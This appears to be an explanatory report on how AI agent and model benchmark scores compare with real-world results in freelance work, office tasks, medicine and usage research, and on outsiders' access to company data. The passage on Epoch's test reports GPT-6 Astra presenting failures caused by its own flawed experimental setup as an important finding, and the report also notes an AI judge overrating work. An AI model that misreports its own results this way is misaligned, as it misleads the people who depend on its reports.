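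These rates can help a client decide whether to try an agent first and hire a freelancer only if it fails. The average project is worth $600, and the Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. If every attempt cost $150 and expensive projects were as likely to succeed as cheap ones, the total for 100 projects would be:

cost = 100 × $150 + (100 − successful projects) × $600

| Best agent | Automation rate | Cost of 100 projects before checking |
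|---|---|---|
| None, freelancers only | – | $60,000 |
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $73,500 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 15.8% | $65,520 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $50,220 |

Trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds on more than a quarter of projects. With Fable 5.2 the client saves $9,780, or about $98 per project, but has to check all 100 results to find the good ones. If checking costs more than that, hiring freelancers from the start is cheaper.

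The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better tools and support as well as better models. For its 2026 tests, the Center gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it. Agents probably would have scored higher in 2025 with the same help.

Small differences in the scores mean little. Anthropic reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project if both attempted all 240. The increase to 41.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

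Higher scores made much of the scepticism about agents out of date. In November 2025, Tech Brew (2025) contrasted the 2.5% result with the hype about agents, and described corrupt or empty files and unfinished work. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* gave the top score as 4.17%, at about the time Fable 5 scored nearly four times as much. The criticism of the older agents was fair, but it was a very poor guide to how agents would perform over the next year.

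The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted this AI judge until its scores matched human judgements of older models, then used it on two newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. The result is a reason to distrust success rates produced by having a model read transcripts, especially when those rates rise with each new release.

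### GDPval and its scores

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test office work more broadly. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

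There is no single current score, because several organisations now use the tasks in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1600. In the standard Elo formula:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference in ratings ÷ 400))

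A lead of 266 points implies that Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that DeepSeek model. An employer can't tell from the lead whether either model's work is as good as a professional's. The GPT-6 Astra announcement lists dozens of test results but no GDPval score.

OpenAI has published some of the tasks, so developers can train on them or on similar ones. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, wrote new tasks of the same kind and kept them private.

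| Model | Score on public tasks | Score on private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 scored 13 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 27 points lower. The model with the lowest public score came first on the private tasks. The private tasks may be harder, but that alone may not explain the uneven drops or the change in ranking. One possible reason is that some models had more practice with tasks like the public ones. A buyer should give more weight to the private scores, though Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that developers need new tasks.

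### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In early 2026, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI three tasks of the kind Epoch's staff do, and it failed all of them. That autumn, Epoch ran a larger test of six models on 11 such tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

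*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch's staff graded the models' work against the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Every result would still have needed revision, and the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score does not mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work.

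Such work is hard to use because its mistakes can be hard to spot in the final report. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who didn't check the experiment's setup could have believed it.

The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep producing disappointing scores even as more of the work is automated.

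In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for employees. That same month, Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two results are compatible because the index counts each project that passes, while Epoch's test measures whether a model is reliable enough to take over a task. Epoch's test is also small, and its graders were judging work that might replace their own.

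### What tests of real work leave out

Even these tests begin after someone has decided what the work is. In the housing office, a manager may ask a clerk to "sort out the heating complaints". The clerk has to find out whether that means answering the letters, chasing the engineer or replacing the boilers. A test brief must be specific enough for judges to grade the result, so its writers have already done much of this work. Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that progress on tests of economic value will correlate with usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

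Test scores also leave out the effort of checking the work. Judges in the Remote Labor Index can compare the agent's version with a professional's, but a real client can't. Sehwag, who works on the index at Scale AI, told HCAMag that an AI design for a window may look good and still be worthless because the dimensions are wrong. A client who can't recognise the mistake in the design won't find it until the window is being installed.

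Someone must also take responsibility for the work. A freelancer who delivers the wrong dimensions can be asked to fix them and may lose the client, but if an agent makes the same mistake, the person who approved its work must deal with the consequences. That person may therefore check everything even when the agent is usually right, which limits the time saved. In medicine, all three omissions can harm patients.

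### Medical diagnosis in tests and in use

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

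The comparison is fairer than Microsoft's first one, from June 2025, in which physicians had no reference materials and scored 20% on the hard cases. But a generalist would normally send a patient like this to a specialist. A simulated patient also answers every question clearly, while real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or leave before their test results arrive. The study is strong evidence that the system can diagnose from good information, but it doesn't show how often a clinic would have that information.

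Good advice may also fail to change what doctors do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

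The public can lose even more of the benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,298 people in Britain, led from the University of Oxford. Each participant received written scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache, and had to decide what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

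| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | 47.0% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

According to the chat records, the benefit disappeared partly because many people left out important symptoms, so the model had less information than in the first row. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of the conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and many users chose badly or ignored the right suggestion. When two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

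These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, and people with a real headache might describe it more fully. But the trial is direct evidence that a model's score on medical questions can be almost useless for predicting how well the public will do with it. That matters for OpenAI's launch claims about health, because the GPT-6 Astra announcement gives a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions but doesn't measure whether anybody acts on those answers.

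Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi kept more of the benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o. OpenAI and Penda ran the study together. The assistant read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at a red warning before going on, but they still made the decision.

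Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The physicians judged the care from written notes, so some of the improvement may come from clinicians writing better notes. Some days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be chance.

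Penda's assistant avoided two of the problems in the Oxford trial. It read the notes automatically, so nobody had to decide when to ask it or which symptoms to mention, and its warnings went to trained people who could tell whether they made sense. Even so, clinicians at first ignored many of the warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians and tracked how they responded, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to about 20%. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching and tracking might benefit much less.

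A later trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025), tested a more modest benefit, time saved on writing notes. It randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two tools that listen to a visit and draft the notes, or to neither. One tool, Nabla, cut the time spent on each note by 9.5%, while the other, Microsoft's DAX, made no significant difference. Physicians used the tools in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla saved no time in the other visits, it cut note time by roughly a third in the visits where physicians used it.

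### Claims and the nearest later measurements

Test scores have predicted results in use best in mathematics, where the test and the real task are nearly the same. In both, the model has to solve a clearly stated problem. Scores have predicted results less well where a person has to give the model the information it needs, recognise a good answer and act on it.

The table includes two sceptical findings alongside the launch claims. Most of the recent claims have no independent test yet, so the table gives the closest available evidence, some of it from older tools.

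| Claim | Nearest later measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores around the top 10% on the bar exam (March 2023) | About the 48th percentile among people who passed | Missed |
| Guided Learning takes pupils from answers to understanding (August 2025) | Test scores 0.26 standard deviations higher in teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone | Met in that setting |
| Fable 5 did two months of a team's work at Stripe in a day (June 2026) | None; users of earlier coding tools wrote 17 times as much code but made only 1.3 times as many releases | Never tested |
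| Mythos 5 speeds up parts of drug design about tenfold (June 2026) | None; an earlier AI-designed drug reached its final trial more than five years after its announcement | Never tested |
| Models like Fable 5 could do "profound good" (June 2026) | None possible | Too vague to test |
| GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems (September 2026) | OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October | Exceeded |
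| MAI-DxO diagnoses hard cases better than physicians (October 2026) | None in clinics; an older model cut diagnostic errors by 16% at Penda | Never tested with patients |
| Sceptical finding: agents fail at 97.5% of freelance projects (October 2025) | Fable 5.2 failed at 58.7% in November 2026 | Overtaken |
| Sceptical finding: AI slows experienced programmers down by 19% (early 2025) | Returning developers took 18% less time with newer tools, though the estimate is very uncertain | Probably overtaken |

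## Can outsiders check the companies' claims?

AI developers hold nearly all the records of how people use their models. They also decide what to study in those records, and favorable results help them sell the models. Their figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't repeat the calculations or know which results a company decided not to publish.

CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) described a "use case information gap". Many companies let researchers test whether a model could cause harm, but gave them no information about how people used it.

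### Critics and companies

In August 2026, Guo reported in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-leads the AI Observatory. The project combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, covering about 5,000 users and 52 models.

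When the Observatory's researchers applied a filter that Anthropic had used to select work-related conversations, it removed 48% of their collection, according to Mint Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). Health or relationships came up in 44.2% of the removed chats, compared with 31.2% in Anthropic's analysis, and sexual content in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%.

A study limited to work can therefore miss much of what people gain or lose from chatbots. But leaving out private chats is reasonable when the question is about work, and Anthropic's January 2026 Index does cover personal use. The Observatory's collection may also contain more casual chat than Claude's real traffic. If so, the filter would remove less than 48% of the real traffic. Anthropic told Guo that its reports address its research teams' specific questions and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not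 respond.

A more serious charge is that OpenAI has held back unwelcome findings. WIRED reported in December 2025 that four people close to the matter thought the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had co-written OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT use. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that in his farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm".

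OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, it described the team's work as rigorous analysis that covers disruption as well as benefits. The same article reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent staff a memo after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world should also "build solutions".

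WIRED's sources are anonymous, and only OpenAI knows which studies it shelved, if any. OpenAI has since published at least one result that doesn't help sales, the table showing no link between heavier ChatGPT use and revenue per employee. But as Forlini noted, the 69-page paper containing that table never addresses customers' return on investment.

The companies have good reasons to withhold the conversations themselves. People tell chatbots about illnesses and debts, and CDT accepts that sharing chat logs raises serious concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Checking what is safe to share also takes staff time.

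Outsiders can learn something by comparing rival companies' reports. David Deming, in *I read the AI usage reports so you...*, finds that the studies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree far more than they differ. Deming helped write OpenAI's study and has friends at all three companies, but has never taken money from an AI lab. Agreement between competitors makes it less likely that one of them invented its figures. But all three could still leave out information when it suits them, such as what happened after the chat.

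### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026, as a compromise, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis with Anthropic Insights and gave the groups only the aggregated results. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each wrote its own questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped word the questions, and the groups tested them on the public WildChat collection, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final design.

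All the conversations in the main studies came from Free, Pro or Max accounts in April and May 2026. Anthropic left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot can't test claims about what companies gain. METR's sample was also limited to people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Anthropic's contracts gave it the right to review users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Its staff read every cluster description before passing it on, and removed or edited those that described how users got around safeguards. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft. Anthropic asked them to correct some of their description of the method, but had no say over their conclusions.

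| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people and Claude divide the work | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Clusters edited or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those clusters | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
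| Full write-up in August 2026 | Published | In preparation | In preparation |

The Oxford percentages exclude one question whose results Anthropic removed completely because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the published data omits those results too.

The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Editing therefore seems to be a normal part of using Claude, but transcript-based estimates of time saved leave it out.

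The group also found that friction was common and often useful, because it made people clarify what they wanted. The measured rate of friction depends heavily on whether the question let Claude answer that there was none. Anthropic also warns that Claude may give clusters exaggerated names, such as "uncredentialed legal advice" for ordinary legal guidance.

In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. But Claude rated both sides of each conversation, so a transcript that seemed friendly to it could raise both ratings. Even if the pattern is real, the influence could go in either direction, because cheerful users may also get warmer replies.

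METR's early results suggest that newer models save users significantly more time. Its sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model, so it could compare the two. METR found that Claude's time estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Even if the estimates are all too high, comparing them can still show a change between models, but part of that change may come from more "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have done by hand.

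The pilot improved on company reports because outsiders chose the questions and Anthropic published the results they received. But Anthropic chose the outside groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them. It also paid for the analysis, supplied the model that read the conversations and made the final decision on what to share. Outsiders couldn't confirm that the sample was random or that Claude's answers matched the conversations. An independent auditor could check the sampling by drawing the sample on Anthropic's servers, and could check the answers by reading a few hundred conversations with the users' consent.

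Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't yet decided how far to expand it. Computing was probably a small part of the cost. At the 2024 estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, running one question over 250,000 conversations would cost about $122, and 20 questions would cost less than $2,500. People take much longer than the computers do, because they have to review designs and read every description, and that work grows with each new study.

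### Histories that users donate

Researchers can bypass the company through data donation, in which users export their own chat histories and give them to the researchers. European data protection law, the GDPR, supports this by giving people a right to the personal data a company holds about them.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used this right to collect 138,231 conversations from 300 people. Half of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, Spain or France. The other half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply but OpenAI's export tool still works. The researchers recruited donors through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them $5 for their conversations.

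For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users. They recruited the users through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs. A program on each user's computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

Two American panels are larger. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people over the year to June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes ChatGPT histories from 5,000 members of YouGov's survey panel, going back to December 2022. Everyone in Epoch AI's sample still used ChatGPT in 2026, so it leaves out people who tried it and gave up, and will tend to exaggerate how much use grows over time.

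Donated chats partly confirm OpenAI's figures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the chats into OpenAI's published categories. The table compares their results with OpenAI's own figures, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Category | Donated chats, four countries | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 28.8% | 28.1% |
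| Writing | 21.5% | 21% |

The match is partly luck, because the donated chats go back to late 2022 and writing still made up 34% of OpenAI's total in July 2024. The researchers also used an OpenAI model and OpenAI's definitions to sort the chats, so any flaw in the model or the definitions would affect both columns.

Work made up 20.8% of the donated conversations, compared with 27% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study. At least part of the gap is because many donors were students and few had salaried office jobs. Both sources show that most use of personal accounts isn't for work.

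Donated chats can also reveal uses that the company's categories hide. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a program group the chats without preset categories, the largest group in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English (7.2%). Health accounted for 17.3% of conversations in Brazil. A public health researcher could use these results to decide what to test, but the study did not measure whether the advice was accurate or whether anyone's health improved.

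Complete histories let researchers follow the same person over time, which they can't do with a random sample of conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with the same users' last three, so new users with different habits can't have caused the change they found. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of users.

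Researchers can even test the answers. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the GDPR collection to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, for a total of 613 users. They then sent 1,000 user prompts to one model from each company and used an AI judge to score the replies. On prompts where OpenAI's model chose to search the web, it scored 3.50 out of 5 for accuracy with search and 2.81 without. Claude searched far more often but scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41).

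The judge's scores were within one point of human scores only 67% to 77% of the time, so small differences like Claude's mean little. But unlike a usage report, the method can compare the same request with and without a feature, and outsiders can repeat the comparison on each new model.

### Who donates, and what they leave out

People who donate their chats differ from people who don't. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users by design. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, about two-thirds of the donors were men. Donors also have to be comfortable sharing their chat history, and payment attracts some people more than others.

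Donated chat histories are most likely to leave out the most private uses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have asked a chatbot about their debts. If a quarter of those 200 donate their histories and half of the other 800 do, researchers receive 50 histories that mention debt and 400 that don't. They would estimate that 11% of users ask about debt, when the true share is 20%. A larger sample wouldn't fix this error, because it comes from who agrees to donate.

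Definitions can matter as much as the choice of donors. Rutgers University reports that health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. When its researchers used a model to check every conversation for health and included emotional support, the share was 22%. A company could honestly publish either number, so comparing two reports requires knowing which definition each one used.

The Rutgers team also looked for signs that people check what they read. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics and mentioned an outside source in 0.36%. They may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, so these figures are a minimum, but they are still a reason not to assume that users catch a chatbot's mistakes.

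Donation doesn't fully solve the access problem either. Karnam and colleagues promised to keep the chats on secure servers, share them with nobody and delete them within three years of finishing the project. That protects the donors, but other researchers can't recheck the analysis, just as they can't recheck OpenAI's.

Researchers can check findings from any kind of chat record against surveys. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which tasks they used AI for. They found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many chats to activities common to many occupations. Researchers often can't tell from a transcript of someone editing a letter whether the writer is a housing clerk or a lawyer, but the writer can report this in a survey.

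### Public collections of chats

Anyone can download a public collection of conversations and repeat an analysis of it. But these collections come from unusual settings. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Its users knew their conversations could be published, so they may have avoided anything private.

According to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had only one conversation. Only 837 met the activity requirements for the GDPR study, and even a sample of 300 of those averaged just 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6 for the donors. Long tasks with many corrections, where a chatbot might save the most time, are therefore rare in WildChat.

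Other collections consist of chats that people have chosen to share through a public link. *sharetrawl* had 244,484 of these from nine platforms in September 2026. It is updated weekly, so it is more current than most public collections, which lag real traffic by 6 to 12 months. But people may share a chat because it was funny, impressive or alarming, so a success rate from such chats would be weak evidence of how well models do in everyday office work.

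Public collections are best for testing methods, as in Anthropic's pilot, and for comparing models when nobody else will publish the data. Researchers can't use them to estimate how many people benefit.

### What the law can require

Consumer protection law gives regulators some power over launch claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and that the company had developed it for academic writing. The case resembles many gaps between test scores and real use, because the tool may have worked in one setting but the company advertised it for others.

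The FTC had also acted in 2024 against DoNotPay, which called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

The same principle could apply to frontier models, particularly to numerical claims. OpenAI's figure of 47% less time per computer task is specific enough for a regulator to ask for the evidence. Advertisers also need support for factual claims they make through customer testimonials, so Anthropic might still be responsible for the claim of two months of saved work that it quotes from Stripe. EU law also lets courts and authorities demand evidence for factual claims in advertising to consumers.

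None of these rules gives the public the underlying data. A company has to be able to justify its claim to a regulator, and the regulator has to decide that the claim is worth investigating.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by letting approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission must first designate the service, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health, or measures against those risks. A study of dangerous medical advice on a designated service might qualify, but a study of whether the service saves clerks time probably would not.

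That leaves the GDPR's right of access as the most useful legal tool for studying ordinary chatbot use, but each request covers only one person's data. According to Mint Research, Anton Leicht has proposed a broader rule requiring AI developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies, which already handle confidential records on pay and employment. If the Danish agency also held usage records, researchers could link them to pay without relying on workers' memories of how often they used a chatbot.

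### A checklist for a credible study

Better access to chats would still not show what would have happened without the model. Suppose the housing office's supplier claims that its new AI tool gets tenants' repairs done faster. A study that could convince a sceptical buyer would need five things:

1. A registered plan. Before the trial starts, the evaluators publish what they will measure, for how long and how they will analyse it. If they measured ten unrelated outcomes of a useless tool and tested each at the usual 5% level, they would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding at least one apparent effect. A plan that names the main outcome stops them from choosing the luckiest one afterwards.
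2. A comparison group. Half of the teams, chosen at random, get the tool first, and the others keep whatever they use now, including any free chatbot. The evaluators count everyone in the team to which chance assigned them, even clerks who never open the tool.
3. An outcome that matters to the people the work is for. Here that is the number of days until the boiler works, along with repeat complaints and all staff hours, including checking. The number of letters drafted can help explain the result but can't replace it.
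4. Independent analysis. The supplier may pay, but someone without a stake in the tool should hold the original records, run the analysis and be able to confirm that the trial took place. The published study should state who paid, who held the data and which version of the model the clerks used.
5. Publication whatever the result. The contract should set a date and give the supplier no veto, apart from a short review for private or confidential information. Anthropic's agreements with its pilot partners already allow them to publish unwelcome findings. A buyer can ask a supplier for the same clause, and for a list of every trial it has started, including those it never published.
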